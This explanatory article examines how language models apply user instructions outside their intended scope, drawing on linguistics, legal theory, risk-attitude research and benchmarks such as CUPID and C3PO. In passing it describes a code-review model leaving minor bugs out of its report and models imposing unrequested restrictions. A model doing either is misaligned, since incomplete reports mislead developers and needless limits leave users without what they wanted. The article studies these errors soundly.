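# Overgeneralisation from instructions in language models

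## What an instruction covers and what it means to overgeneralise it

Language models often apply an instruction to requests that its author never had in mind. For example, a user asks an assistant to draft an email to her manager. The draft opens with a smiling face, so she types "no emojis", and the model removes it. A week later, she asks the same assistant for a message inviting friends to a birthday party. The model leaves out emojis again, although she uses many in her own messages to friends. She never specified whether the instruction applied only to work emails or to messages to friends as well.

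An instruction is a statement in words of how the model should behave. Its scope is the set of requests that the person who gave it meant it to cover. Overgeneralisation is the tendency to apply an instruction outside its scope, and a single instance, such as the plain party invitation, is an over-application. The opposite error, under-application, is failing to apply an instruction to a request inside its scope. If the user meant her instruction to cover all her work emails, and the model opens the next one with a smiling face again, it has under-applied the instruction. Correcting one error can easily cause the other. A model that applied every instruction only to the current message would never over-apply one, but its users would have to keep repeating their instructions.

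*RLVF* (Stephan, Khazatsky and colleagues, 2024), an early attempt to measure the problem, started from a similar case, the instruction "Don't use emojis when drafting emails to my boss." It classified requests by their relation to an instruction, in a way that is useful well beyond its own experiment. One of its sample instructions is to answer specific Python coding questions with code alone and no explanation. A request to write a basic queue in Python is in-scope because the instruction covers it. A question about when the Haitian revolution began is out-of-scope because it has nothing to do with the instruction. Near-scope requests resemble the covered ones in wording or topic, but the instruction does not cover them. An example from the paper is "Is Python or Julia more popular for NLP?" (NLP is the processing of human language by computer), which mentions Python but can't be usefully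 answered with a code snippet. In the emoji case, if the user meant her work emails, an email to a friend is near-scope and a question about tax law is out-of-scope.

The sentence about the boss states its own scope, so a model that reads it and then strips emojis from a note to a friend has ignored an explicit limit. If the instruction is only "no emojis", a model that does the same has guessed the scope wrongly. The definition of scope is also imprecise in some cases. A user looking at one email may have had no intention about party invitations, and whether the model went too far by applying the instruction to them is then a matter of judgement.

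### Where an instruction can sit

The simplest place for an instruction is the current message, next to the work it concerns. A developer (a person or company building a product on a model) can instead put it in the system prompt, text that comes before the conversation and sets out how the model should behave. Anthropic's guide *Prompting best practices* includes a one-sentence example that gives the model the role of a coding assistant specialising in Python. Many products also have a settings field, where users describe once how they want every answer to look. Some products have a memory, which stores facts and preferences about a user and supplies them to the model in later conversations. A standing instruction is one that stays in place across many requests, in a system prompt, a settings field or a project file.

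The remaining way to give a model an instruction is through training. A developer can fine-tune a model, which means training an existing model further on chosen examples or rewards, until it follows the instruction without having it in the prompt. Stephan and colleagues contrast this with keeping feedback in the prompt, where the text has to accompany every future query and, as feedback accumulates, it becomes difficult to tell which pieces apply to the current request. Fine-tuning removes the need to keep this text in the prompt, but it also leaves the model with no instruction to reread in doubtful cases.

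Each move away from the current message tends to remove some context. In the original conversation, the email to the manager appears just above the words "no emojis". A memory entry might keep only "prefers no emojis", so a person or machine reading it later lacks the best clue to what the user was talking about.

*Our approach to the Model Spec* explains OpenAI's published description of how its models should behave. Under that description, instructions come from OpenAI, developers and users, and each has a level of authority that decides which one prevails in a conflict. These levels do not determine which requests an instruction covers. In the party invitation example, one user gave one instruction, so there is no conflict, and the question is whether the instruction applies to this request. OpenAI treats underspecified instructions as a separate issue, especially when a model acts on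 its own and must fill in details.

### Why the words leave the scope open

People leave scope out of instructions because they needn't say more than the purpose requires when the listener can infer the rest. In *Logic and Conversation*, the philosopher H. P. Grice (1975) separated what a speaker says from what she "implicates", or conveys without saying. In his example, someone asks how a friend is doing in his new job at a bank and is told that he is doing quite well, likes his colleagues, and hasn't been to prison yet. The speaker has said only that the friend hasn't been to prison, but the listener can infer the hint that he might be the type to give in to temptation, because both parties assume cooperation. Under Grice's cooperative principle, speakers should make contributions that suit the accepted purpose of the exchange at the stage it has reached. Two of the maxims under it concern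 quantity: speakers should give as much information as the current purpose requires, and no more. Grice was thinking mainly of exchanges of information, but he noted that the scheme needs widening to cover directing the actions of others, as an instruction to a model does.

When the user and the model both have the draft, "no emojis" satisfies both maxims. Adding "in this email to my manager" would supply information that nobody needs. Grice was unsure whether the maxim against saying too much was necessary, but one reason he gave for it was that surplus information can mislead, because listeners look for a point in it. Someone who reads "no emojis in emails to my manager" may conclude that emojis are welcome in emails to everybody else.

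Problems start when an instruction stays in force after the conversation in which it was given. Grice held that how much a speaker must spell out depends on the purpose and stage of the conversation. A week later, the conversation and its purpose are different, and words that were complete when the user typed them no longer are. A human assistant could fill the gaps by knowing the office, the manager and the friends, but models often have none of that knowledge. Anthropic advises developers to think of Claude as a brilliant new employee who lacks context on their norms and workflows.

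Spelling everything out would narrow the gap between an instruction's wording and its purpose but would not close it, for a reason familiar from legal theory. Schauer (1991), in *Rules and the Rule of Law*, described a rule as a generalisation that stands in for a purpose. A minimum driving age of sixteen is meant to keep irresponsible drivers off the road, but it also excludes some responsible fifteen-year-olds and admits many reckless adults. A rule is over-inclusive where it covers cases outside its purpose, and under-inclusive where it misses cases within it. A "No dogs allowed" sign on a restaurant door excludes a well-behaved guide dog but does not cover bears or pigs. Schauer argued that the larger the category a rule uses, the more likely it is to misfit in both ways. Even a rule that fits every case its author can think of may fail in unforeseen circumstances.

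Suppose the user's purpose was to look professional in front of her manager. "No emojis" is over-inclusive, because it also covers the birthday party. Narrowing it to "No emojis in emails to my manager" makes it under-inclusive, because it misses a chat message to the same manager and an email to the manager's own boss. She could keep adding clauses, but each new one would also cover too much or too little in some cases.

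Schauer distinguished two ways of treating a rule when following it would not serve its purpose. A decision-maker can treat it as a rule of thumb and depart from it to serve the purpose, or treat it as entrenched, so that its terms are a reason to obey even when the result defeats the purpose. He regarded these as points on a continuum. Between them is a decision-maker who judges each case afresh but counts the value of having a rule among the considerations.

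People want different points on that continuum from the same model. A developer whose software has to read the model's output wants a formatting rule followed to the letter every time, while the user with the party invitation wants the model to follow the purpose of the instruction. *Prompting Claude Opus 4.8*, Anthropic's guide to one of its 2026 models, describes a case where following the letter may well have hurt the developer. When a prompt for reviewing code says not to nitpick, the model may search just as thoroughly as before but leave the bugs it judges too minor out of its report. The developer presumably wanted less noise, but the strict reading also removes bugs that the developer would have wanted to hear about.

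Narrowing an instruction is not necessarily safer than widening it. Schauer observed that letting the guide dog in seems to claim less authority than extending the ban to pigs, but he added that this depends on how one ranks the two kinds of error and on how strongly one presumes that a rule-maker who left something out meant to leave it out. He cited Grice on the second point. The emoji rule raises the same doubt, because the user may have left out friends to exempt them or may never have thought of them.

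### Weighing the readings

We can use Bayes' rule to weigh the possible readings against each other. Each reading has a prior, which is its probability before the user typed anything. We multiply that prior by the probability that a person with that reading in mind would have used these exact words. We then divide each product by the sum of all the products, so that the results add up to one. All the inputs in the table are invented to illustrate the arithmetic.

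| What the user meant | Prior | Chance of a bare "no emojis" | Product | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| This email only | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.18 | 0.27 |
| All work emails | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.30 | 0.45 |
| All writing | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.18 | 0.27 |

Grice is relevant to the third column. A person who wants emojis gone from everything has no limit to mention, so she nearly always uses the bare wording. A person who means something narrower sometimes adds "here" or "at work", but more often she leaves the limit out because the context makes it obvious to her.

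Dividing each product by their sum, 0.66, gives the posteriors in the last column, which add up to slightly less than one because of rounding. The instruction covers the next work email if the user meant all work emails or all writing, which has a probability of about 0.73. It covers a chat with a friend only if she meant all writing, which has a probability of about 0.27. It is therefore consistent to apply the instruction to the email but not to the chat.

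The wording raised the probability of "all writing" only from 0.20 to 0.27, because most people who mean a narrower rule also say just "no emojis". If those people left out the limit only one time in ten, a bare "no emojis" would raise the probability to 0.69. The right inference therefore depends on how people usually phrase instructions, and a model that assumes they say exactly what they mean will interpret their rules too broadly. Later evidence can matter far more than the wording. Suppose the user pastes in a note she wrote to a friend, full of heart emojis, and that such a note has a probability of 0.05 if she dislikes emojis everywhere and 0.5 otherwise. The probability of "all writing" then drops to about 0.04.

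Even a model that reasons well will make some errors. Of a thousand users in this position, about 270 want no emojis anywhere. Removing emojis from everyone's messages to friends over-applies the instruction for the other 730 users, while leaving them in under-applies it for the 270. Leaving them in is the better choice if both mistakes are equally bad, though the harm from a wrong guess varies a good deal with the recipient and the task.

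*Task Ambiguity in Humans and Language Models* (Tamkin, Handa and colleagues, 2022) compared people and models on guesses of roughly this kind before the current assistants existed. It introduced AmbiBench, a set of six sorting tasks in which every sentence has two features and only one determines whether the correct label is X or Y. For example, "The duck is in the canyon" mentions both an animal and an outdoor place. In the first experiment, each participant saw two labelled sentences that fit both readings, and an instruction that either named the relevant feature or withheld it. Without the name, people and many of the models were right about half the time, no better than guessing. The exception was negation ("may not be in the film studio"), where people scored 100% even without the name, perhaps because a "not" stands out to them. With the name, people were perfect on five of the six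 tasks. Only two of OpenAI's models, text-davinci-002 and text-davinci-003, came close. Both were large and trained on human feedback, and neither size nor that training was enough alone.

In a second experiment, with up to twenty labelled examples, text-davinci-002 did better than the human participants. Tamkin and colleagues cautioned against calling this superhuman, since the participants came from a single pool and may have grown tired. Every model also fell well short of an ideal Bayesian learner, which guesses until the examples rule out one of the tasks and makes no mistakes after that. Fine-tuning an older model on 272 ambiguous examples brought it level with text-davinci-002 on tasks absent from its training, while fine-tuning on similar unambiguous examples brought no improvement. All these models are long out of date, and the test was easier in one respect than interpreting a remark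 about emojis, because it had only two candidate tasks and such a remark has no fixed list of readings.

### Generalising is often what the user wants

Generalising from an instruction is a fault only when it goes too far. A user who corrects the date format in the first row of a table wants the same format in the other forty rows, and a user who mentions a nut allergy while asking for one recipe wants the model to account for it in the next one.

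Anthropic's guidance for Opus 4.8 gives an example of too little generalisation. It says the model reads prompts literally, particularly at low effort settings, and does not carry an instruction over from one item to the next unless the prompt asks for it. It therefore advises developers who want formatting throughout a document to ask for it in every section, "not just the first one". Anthropic considers this a strength for automated pipelines, where predictable output matters most. Anthropic's *Claude Opus 4.7* reported a similar change in that earlier model, which followed instructions literally where previous models had read them loosely or skipped parts. As a result, prompts written for the older models sometimes gave unexpected results. Anthropic is describing its own products in both cases and gives no error rates.

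The literal wording of "no emojis" does not settle its scope. Suppose a user says it when asking for a work email, and means it to cover all her work emails. A model that applies it to everything will also leave emojis out of a party invitation, while one that applies it only to the current email may use them in her next work email.

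## Preferences that change with the domain and the cost of one rule for all

A wrong guess about an instruction's scope does harm only when the person wants different things in different contexts. Someone with a nut allergy has it at every meal, so an assistant that leaves nuts out of all the meals it plans for her makes no mistake. But if a user wants no emojis in messages to her manager and likes them in messages to friends, an assistant that drops them everywhere makes her messages to friends worse.

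Xie, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey on Personalized and Pluralistic Preference Alignment in Large Language Models*, write a user's preferences as a function r(x, y, u), a number for how well response y to request x suits user u. The request is one of the inputs, so the same user can like a style in one request and dislike it in the next. To see what a single instruction does, take two responses to the same request, one that follows the instruction and one that ignores it, and subtract their values:

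d(x) = r(x, followed, u) − r(x, ignored, u)

If d has the same positive value for every request, the user wants the instruction followed everywhere and overgeneralisation can't hurt her. If d varies but stays above zero, following it everywhere still helps, though more in some places than in others. The harm starts when d changes sign, because the instruction then makes some responses worse than they would have been without it. (Scope depends on what the person meant, while d measures what would suit her. They come apart when she forgets an exception, but for most purposes we can treat a positive d as the mark of an in-scope request.)

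The damage overgeneralisation can do depends on how often people's preferences reverse from one domain to another, rather than only becoming stronger or weaker.

### How far people's attitudes vary by domain

Psychologists have studied this closely in attitudes to risk. Some older questionnaires asked about dilemmas from many parts of life and combined the answers into one score for risk appetite. Weber, Blais and Betz (2002), in *A Domain-specific Risk-attitude Scale*, scored five domains separately: financial, health and safety, recreational, ethical and social. They asked 560 American undergraduates how likely they were to do things such as co-sign a friend's car loan, drive home after three drinks, try bungee jumping, cheat on an exam or speak their mind on an unpopular issue. A month later they brought back a smaller group, chosen to range from very cautious to very bold. In each domain,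 they classed a student as risk-averse if the score was more than one standard deviation below the group's mean, risk-seeking if more than one above, and neutral in between.

Weber and colleagues classified 116 students by their attitude to risk in five domains. None was risk-averse in all five, and only four were risk-seeking in all five. They concluded that a person's appetite for risk is not consistent across domains. But 41 students were neutral throughout, 39 mixed averse with neutral, 30 mixed neutral with seeking, and only two were averse in one domain and seeking in another. If attitudes in the five domains had been unrelated, we would expect about 33 such students, given how many were averse or seeking in each domain. The students' attitudes therefore differed between domains mostly in degree. The labels also compare each student with the others, so a "risk-seeking" student may still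 turn down most risks.

Weber and colleagues then looked for something steadier underneath. They modelled the likelihood of doing a risky thing as

a × expected benefit + b × perceived risk + c

where b is the person's attitude to risk as she herself sees it. In all or most domains, 99 of the 116 students had a negative b, meaning that they avoided what looked risky to them. Students who would happily go bungee jumping mostly thought it fairly safe, or expected to enjoy it a great deal.

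The same may be true of many instructions. A user's choice of when to use emojis may seem erratic, even though she always wants to look serious to people who judge her work. In Schauer's terms, that wish is the purpose behind the rule, and a model that identified it could work out much of the rule's scope by itself. The risk data only partly support this, since the size of b in one domain did not predict its size in another.

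Blais and Weber (2006), in *A Domain-Specific Risk-Taking (DOSPERT) scale for adult populations*, gave a shorter version of the scale to 359 adults in English and French. They found that 87% of the variation in risk taking lay within individuals, across the five domains, and only 13% between individuals. Much of the variation within individuals is common to everyone. On a scale from 6 to 42, the average score was 32.6 for social risks, such as disagreeing with an authority figure, and 16.9 for ethical ones, such as having an affair with someone who is married. In their analysis of variance, average differences between domains account for about half of the variation within individuals. An assistant could learn that half from other people. The rest is a mixture of measurement error and the person's own departures from the usual pattern, and to learn those departures the assistant needs evidence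 about that person.

Reversals of preference are easier to find when people choose between a human adviser and a machine. *Let the Machine Decide* (Castelo, Bos and Lehmann, 2019) summarises experiments in which people preferred algorithms to human experts for analysing data or giving directions, but preferred human experts for hiring staff or recommending romantic partners. The original study asked about 26 tasks, and *Language Models Exhibit Inconsistent Biases Towards Algorithmic Agents and Human Experts* (Bo, Mok and Anderson, 2026) reports that people trusted the algorithm less in 20 of them (77%). A rule such as "people prefer human advice" would hold for most of these tasks but fail on the other six.

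Castelo and colleagues also ran advertisements offering dating or financial advice from either a person or an algorithm. For dating advice, 2.1% of viewers clicked when the adviser was human and 0.5% when it was an algorithm. For financial advice, the rates were 1.8% and 1.6%. Boston University's *Task-Dependent Algorithm Aversion* (2020) reports this as no difference. The preference for a human adviser was therefore about four to one for dating advice and nearly vanished for financial advice, but it did not reverse. The journal abstract by Castelo, Bos and Lehmann reports over 56,000 participants in two field studies and over 1,400 in four online laboratory studies. Clicking on an advertisement is weak evidence of trust, and the studies were done before people could consult chatbots.

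Another of their experiments kept the task the same and changed only its description. Participants could rely on an algorithm to predict a stock index. Reliance averaged 0.41 when the researchers presented stock prices as a matter of objective numerical indicators, and 0.22 when they presented them as driven by feelings and intuition. The gap nearly closed (0.40 against 0.36) among participants who had read that algorithms can make art and understand emotions. A label like "finance" therefore isn't enough to tell what a user wants, because people can disagree about whether the same task calls for calculation or judgement.

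More recent work on AI also finds that preferences depend on the task. *AI aversion or appreciation?* (2025), a meta-analysis in *Psychological Bulletin*, pooled research that compared people's preferences for AI and for humans. Coders rated how capable people would think the AI was in each study's setting and how far the task called for personal treatment. According to MIT's *How we really judge AI*, people favoured AI only when they thought it more capable than humans and saw no need for personalisation. MIT Sloan's summary, which counts more than 160 studies and over 80,000 participants, gives forecasting a product's sales and dating a painting to its period as examples that met both conditions. So someone can welcome an assistant's forecast but resent its advice about her own life, even if she thinks it competent at both.

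Zehnle, Hildebrand and Valenzuela (2025) analysed 440 effect sizes from 76,142 participants and found a mild average aversion to AI, about a fifth of a standard deviation. Its size varied systematically with the domain and with what researchers called the AI. They argue that the aversion is changing quickly and often results from how researchers study it, so the average is a poor guide to how people feel about any one use of AI, and it may not hold next year.

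Language models may not reproduce this variety. Bo and colleagues asked eight models from 2024 to rate their trust in a human expert and in an algorithm on 27 tasks, 26 of them Castelo's. Five of the eight rated the human significantly higher on every task. The researchers then showed the models both advisers' track records on six of the tasks and asked them to bet on one adviser. The models tended to bet on the algorithm, even when it had done worse. A model that used its own stated ratings to guess where a user wants human advice would miss the tasks on which people prefer the algorithm.

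In privacy, a preference can reverse when only the recipient changes. A patient wants her doctor to know about her depression, but she could lose a promotion if her employer found out. The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum's theory of contextual integrity starts from cases like this. On her account, each setting, such as medicine, work or friendship, has its own norms for how information should flow, so people don't simply divide facts into secret and public ones. The norms depend on the sender, the recipient, the person the information is about, the kind of information, and the terms on which it is shared (in confidence, for example, or because the law requires it). Sharing information against the norms of the setting violates privacy, even if several people already knew it.

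Nissenbaum's norms belong to a society rather than to one user, but the five inputs also apply to instructions. Suppose a user says "don't mention my diagnosis" while drafting a message to colleagues. If she later asks for a summary of her history for a new doctor, following that instruction would omit the fact the doctor most needs. Oomen, Gonçalves and Mols (2024) used Nissenbaum's theory to study how people on Facebook and Reddit discussed seven AI innovations, to complement experiments on trust that leave out the wider setting.

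### What one rule for all requests costs

How bad overgeneralisation is depends on three quantities: how many requests the instruction covers, how much it helps there, and how much it hurts elsewhere. Let p be the share of a user's requests that are in scope. Let g be the average gain from applying the instruction to one of those, compared with ignoring it, and let l be the average loss from applying it to any other request. A model that ignores the instruction altogether scores zero. A model that applies it everywhere earns, on average per request,

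p·g − (1 − p)·l

This is above zero when p·g > (1 − p)·l. Moving the terms in p to one side gives p·(g + l) > l, and so

p > l / (g + l)

If the gain from applying the rule in scope (g) equals the loss from applying it out of scope (l), the blanket rule beats no rule only when more than half of all requests are in scope. If the loss is four times the gain, the break-even share rises to 80%. The share is very low for the nut allergy, because ignoring the allergy could be fatal, while an unnecessary nut-free recipe barely inconveniences the user. With g at 99 and l at 1, for example, the rule is worth applying everywhere even if only 2% of requests are in scope.

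Most models fall somewhere between always and never. The appropriate application rate (AAR) is the share of cases where the preference should apply and the model applies it. The misapplication rate (MR) is the share of cases where the model should leave the preference out and applies it anyway. Researchers have measured both, but invented figures are enough to show how they combine. The value per request is

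p·AAR·g − (1 − p)·MR·l

If p = 0.3 and g = l = 1, a model that follows the instruction nine times out of ten regardless of the request has AAR = MR = 0.9 and a value of 0.27 − 0.63 = −0.36. The user would be better off if the model had no information about her preference. A more selective model with an AAR of 0.85 and an MR of 0.10 has a value of 0.255 − 0.07, or about +0.19. Over a thousand requests, the indiscriminate model applies the rule correctly 270 times and wrongly 630 times. The selective model applies it correctly 255 times and wrongly 70 times, which is 15 fewer correct applications and 560 fewer mistakes.

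Perfect selectivity would be worth 0.30 here. The selective model falls short of that by 0.115, with 0.045 lost to under-application and 0.07 to over-application. Each extra percentage point of AAR adds 0.003 and each extra point of MR subtracts 0.007, so raising AAR by ten points is worthwhile only if MR rises by less than about 4.3 points. If 80% of requests were in scope, the same gain in AAR would justify a rise in MR of up to 40 points. To tell whether a model applies preferences too readily or not readily enough, a developer therefore needs to know what share of its users' requests are in scope, as well as the two rates.

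The break-even formula also works for a single request if p is the probability that the request is in scope. In the emoji example, that probability is 0.73 for the next work email, which is above the threshold of 0.5 for equal gain and loss. If a wrong application did four times as much harm as a right one did good, the threshold would be 0.8 and the email would be below it.

A high average success rate can hide rare but serious errors. Suppose nine tenths of a user's requests are casual, and a joke in the reply is worth 1 to her. The remaining tenth are letters to banks and landlords, where a joke is worth −20. A model that adds a joke every time pleases her in nine requests out of ten, but the average value per request is 0.9 − 2.0 = −1.1.

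### What a single complaint leaves unknown

A model could avoid most of this harm if it could tell whether a user wants more or less of a behaviour in each domain, but it usually has much less information than that. People give feedback when something has gone wrong, so their instructions come from the domain where the model's default behaviour worked worst. The user who objected to the emoji in the email to her manager may already have received fifty cheerful messages for friends and said nothing because they were fine.

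Her silence is also evidence, though it accumulates slowly. Suppose she complains about one in ten of the responses she dislikes (an invented figure, like the others here). The chance that she wouldn't complain about any of twenty emoji-filled notes to friends would be 12% if she disliked emojis everywhere, and 100% if she liked them in those notes. Twenty such notes without a complaint would therefore lower the probability that she wants no emojis anywhere from the earlier 0.27 to about 0.04.

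A model that drops emojis everywhere after the first complaint tends not to get the feedback that would correct this overgeneralisation. When it writes a plain note to a friend of the user, she may add a heart herself without telling the model. She is also less likely to notice a missing emoji than an unwanted one.

Evidence from one domain is also a weak guide to another. Among 357 students who took a revised version of Weber and colleagues' questionnaire, the average absolute correlation between scores in different domains was 0.26. A correlation of that size means that one score accounts for about 7% of the variation in the other. Some pairs were more closely related, such as ethics and health (0.61), and some were nearly unrelated, such as investment and health (0.04). Nobody has shown that tastes in tone or format behave the same way, but the spread suggests that how far a model should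 carry an instruction depends on both the domain it came from and the domain where it would be applied.

Xie and colleagues describe the shortage of data as a general problem in personalisation, because one user's interactions are often too few to learn from. Systems can get around this by pooling data from people with similar tastes, or from people who temporarily want the same thing because they came for the same purpose, such as users of a therapy chatbot. Pooling should capture the part of a preference that most people share in a given domain.

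It fails when two people use the same words but intend different scopes. Two colleagues might each type "keep it short" after receiving a long draft of a status report. One dislikes all long text. The other wants short reports, which make up 30% of her requests, and full explanations for everything else. The words, task and workplace are the same, so the model has no evidence to distinguish them. With g = l = 1, applying the rule everywhere is worth +1 per request to the first user and −0.4 to the second. The average is +0.3, so a developer who looked only at average satisfaction would conclude that the blanket rule works.

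### CUPID: preferences tied to people, places and tools

To tell such users apart, a model has to look at what each has said in different situations. *CUPID* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models can do this. The benchmark gives a model one user's past conversations and a new request, and the model has to work out which of the user's preferences applies.

The paper defines a context factor as an element of the user's world that influences a conversation, such as a person, object, place, tool or activity. A contextual preference is a value, criterion or constraint that the user holds when that factor is involved. In the opening example, a researcher wants help revising papers. She wants to focus on classical methods when working with Dr. Chen, because the two have disagreed before, and to embrace computational methods when working with Dr. Park, who is keen on them. Many of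 the preferences are quite demanding. One requires instructions to break a procedure into numbered micro-steps, with checks after each major section.

Kim and colleagues generated the data mainly with Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They created 252 fictional users and had the model write eight context factors for each, along with a preference for each factor and a short backstory explaining it. At least two of a user's factors carried opposing preferences. The model then planned thirteen sessions in chronological order, the last of which contained the test request. Two earlier sessions involved the same factor and preference as the test request, and two involved the factor with the opposing preference. Two sessions from further back involved the test request's factor when the user still held the opposite preference.

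Two language models then acted out each session, one as the user and the other as the assistant. The simulated user opened with a request that named the factor but not the preference. It scored each reply from 1 to 10 against the hidden preference and gave feedback that hinted at the problem without stating the preference. This continued until a reply scored 10, and a typical conversation lasted about six turns. People recruited online checked that the preferences came out in the conversations and that the new request did not reveal the answer. The researchers revised about 9% of the cases by hand.

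Each of the 756 test cases has eight past sessions and one new request. In a third of them ("consistent"), at least one past session shares the request's factor and preference. Another third ("contrastive") also includes a session where a different factor came with the opposite preference. In the final third ("changing"), the user used to hold the opposite preference about the same factor.

Models had to state the preference that applied to the new request and write a response that satisfied it. To score the stated preference, GPT-4o broke it and the true preference into short checklists and matched the items, giving half marks for partial matches. Precision is the share of the stated preference that belongs to the true one, and recall is the share of the true preference that the stated one covers. Low precision resembles over-application, since the model has included something that doesn't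 belong, and low recall resembles under-application. The F1 score combines the two and is high only when both are. GPT-4o also graded the written responses from 1 to 10.

| Model | Precision | Recall | F1 | F1 with relevant sessions only | Written response (1–10) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 49.1 | 64.6 | 55.8 | 76.3 | 7.16 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 42.0 | 59.5 | 49.3 | 70.8 | 7.68 |
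| Gemini 2.0 Pro | 40.1 | 63.5 | 49.2 | 71.4 | 6.47 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 40.9 | 56.9 | 47.6 | 71.0 | 5.78 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 37.8 | 53.7 | 44.4 | 66.8 | 6.54 |
| GPT-4o | 36.6 | 52.1 | 43.0 | 65.8 | 6.46 |
| o3-mini | 33.6 | 47.9 | 39.5 | 57.1 | 6.76 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 32.8 | 44.9 | 37.9 | 67.7 | 6.14 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 30.2 | 45.1 | 36.2 | 66.5 | 4.93 |
| Mistral 7B | 26.9 | 30.7 | 28.6 | 52.5 | 4.76 |

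All ten models had lower precision than recall. Even for the best model, about half of what it inferred was not part of the preference that applied. The models date from early 2025 or earlier, and current systems are much stronger in general, so the pattern of errors is more informative than the scores, which are out of date.

Kim and colleagues read 50 of the worst answers from each of two models. In this sample, 86% of the errors by DeepSeek-R1, the better model overall, came from applying preferences from an irrelevant context. For Llama 3.1 405B the figure was 40%, and another 50% of its errors were shallow guesses from the wording of the new request that ignored what the user had already revealed.

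Both tasks became much easier when the researchers picked out the relevant sessions or preference for the models. Models gained roughly 20 to 30 points of F1 when they were given only the past sessions that shared the current preference. When they were told the preference directly, nine of the ten scored above 8.5 out of 10 on the written response, compared with a range of 4.8 to 7.7 without help. So these models could follow a preference well once they had it, and lost most of their marks by failing to find the one that applied. Precision stayed below 70% even with only the relevant sessions, so some of the irrelevant detail came from those sessions.

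An opposing preference elsewhere in the history lowered scores only slightly. Averaged over the ten models, F1 was about 42 on consistent cases and 40 on contrastive ones. It was 47 on changing cases, which Kim and colleagues had expected to be hard. They traced this to the models' tendency to favour the most recent sessions, which in changing cases usually hold the current preference. When a user wants different things from Dr. Chen and Dr. Park, however, the same tendency leads a model to favour what she wanted from whichever of them she wrote about last.

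Replacing each past conversation with a summary, roughly as a product's memory feature might, raised Mistral 7B's score by 13 points but did little for the strongest models. Most of the improvement was in recall. The summaries helped models extract preferences from all the sessions, but didn't help them pick out the relevant one.

Real histories are harder than these in some ways. Users have far more than eight past conversations, and one request can involve several factors, such as an invitation to a party that the manager will also attend. But Kim and colleagues deliberately chose preferences that common sense can't supply. Most people could guess that a letter to a bank shouldn't contain jokes, whereas nobody could guess the researcher's history with Dr. Chen.

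## Feedback given in one sentence: measuring overgeneralisation and training against it

In the CUPID test, models had to infer a preference from old conversations before they could apply it. Stephan and colleagues had set an easier task in February 2024. They gave a model one sentence that stated both the preference and its domain, such as emails to a boss, but the model still applied the preference in many other contexts. They called this overgeneralisation, measured it for 100 instructions, and then trained the model to do it less.

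The model was Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2, a small open model from 2023, so its scores are weak evidence of how often a current assistant makes the same mistake. The comparison between methods is more useful, because the researchers gave one model the same instructions in six ways and scored under-application and over-application separately.

### One hundred instructions and two scores

Stephan and colleagues wrote half of the instructions themselves and had GPT-4 write the rest. Each instruction asks for a particular behaviour in a particular domain, such as speaking like a pirate when talking about cars, ending emails to the user's boss Sam with "Cheerio, Sasha", or including ASCII art in customer support emails. They told GPT-4 to avoid anything a model would do anyway, such as writing polite work emails, so the instructions are odder than most real preferences. This makes it easier to see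 whether an answer follows them.

GPT-4 also wrote the in-scope and near-scope requests for each instruction. For example, a question about good C++ libraries for trees is near-scope for the instruction to answer Python coding questions with code alone. The researchers drew the out-of-scope requests at random from a public collection of prompts.

To score a method, the researchers compared two answers to each test request, one from the original model and one from the model after it had received the instruction. For 14 of the instructions they had written, a simple rule made the comparison, for example by checking for the word "lol". The rule gave 1 if only the new answer followed the instruction, −1 if only the old one did, and 0 if both or neither did. For the other instructions, GPT-4 rated on a five-point scale which answer followed the instruction better, and the researchers rescaled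 the ratings to between −1 and 1.

S_in is the average of these scores over in-scope requests, so higher is better. S_out is the average size of the scores, ignoring their sign, over near-scope and out-of-scope requests. Lower is better there, because the model's behaviour should not have changed. The combined score gives both equal weight:

S_overall = (S_in + 1 − S_out) / 2

These scores resemble the appropriate application rate and the misapplication rate, but they are not shares of cases. An S_out of 0.5 could mean that half the answers changed completely or that all of them changed partly. S_in can't rise where the original model already did what the instruction asks. Ignoring the sign also makes chance differences between two answers add up instead of cancelling out, so even an unchanged model would probably get an S_out slightly above zero.

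A model that ignored every instruction would have S_in and S_out near zero, and so an S_overall of about 0.5. A method has to score higher than that to be worth using.

### Telling the model to be selective was not enough

The simplest method was prompting, in which the model received the request and the instruction together and was told to apply the instruction only where applicable. In a variant with step-by-step reasoning, the model wrote two or three sentences on whether the instruction applied before answering.

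The other methods change the model itself. Supervised context distillation trains a model to give the same answers without an instruction as it gives with the instruction in its prompt. In this study, the training answers were ones the model had revised to follow the instruction, all for in-scope requests. A version with negative examples also trained on the model's original answers to near-scope and out-of-scope requests, to show which answers should stay the same. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains on pairs of answers and makes the better one more likely relative to the worse one. Stephan and colleagues tried it alone on in-scope pairs and as part of their own method, C3PO (Contextualized Critiques with Constrained Preference Optimization).

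| Method | S_in (higher is better) | S_out (lower is better) | S_overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.677 | 0.503 | 0.587 |
| Prompting with step-by-step reasoning | 0.402 | 0.246 | 0.578 |
| Supervised context distillation | 0.470 | 0.269 | 0.601 |
| The same with negative examples | 0.367 | 0.133 | 0.617 |
| DPO alone | 0.326 | 0.517 | 0.405 |
| C3PO | 0.563 | 0.150 | 0.707 |

Prompting produced the best adherence but nearly the worst overgeneralisation, with an S_out of 0.503. This happened even though the instruction named its domain and the prompt told the model to be selective. Mistral evidently could not follow that guidance reliably. A stronger model might, but the results in this table can't confirm it.

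Reasoning about whether the instruction applied halved S_out, but S_in fell by slightly more (0.275 against 0.257). The model became less likely to apply instructions anywhere and no better at distinguishing where they applied. Negative examples helped context distillation a little, reducing S_out by 0.136 and S_in by 0.103. The overall scores of these four methods differ by at most about 0.04, with standard errors of 0.02 to 0.03, so the study gives little reason to prefer any one of them.

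DPO alone did worse than ignoring the instructions would have. Its high S_out is unsurprising, since its training data contained no request where the old behaviour was right. Its low S_in is more surprising, but one of the paper's sample answers suggests that training may have damaged the model's writing. The instruction was to use a question-and-answer format in informational brochures for a healthcare clinic, and the near-scope request was to discuss the development of a chatbot that helps patients with health insurance. After DPO, the model wrote its whole answer as questions and answers, and soon began repeating nearly identical ones about how the chatbot "handles" user privacy, user engagement, user support and so on.

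After context distillation, the model again turned everything in this request into questions and answers. With prompting, it wrote a fairly normal project plan, then added an unrequested section about question-and-answer brochures for the clinic. After C3PO, it wrote an ordinary seven-step plan. It did use the question-and-answer format for an actual brochure, although one answer broke off after "These programs include:".

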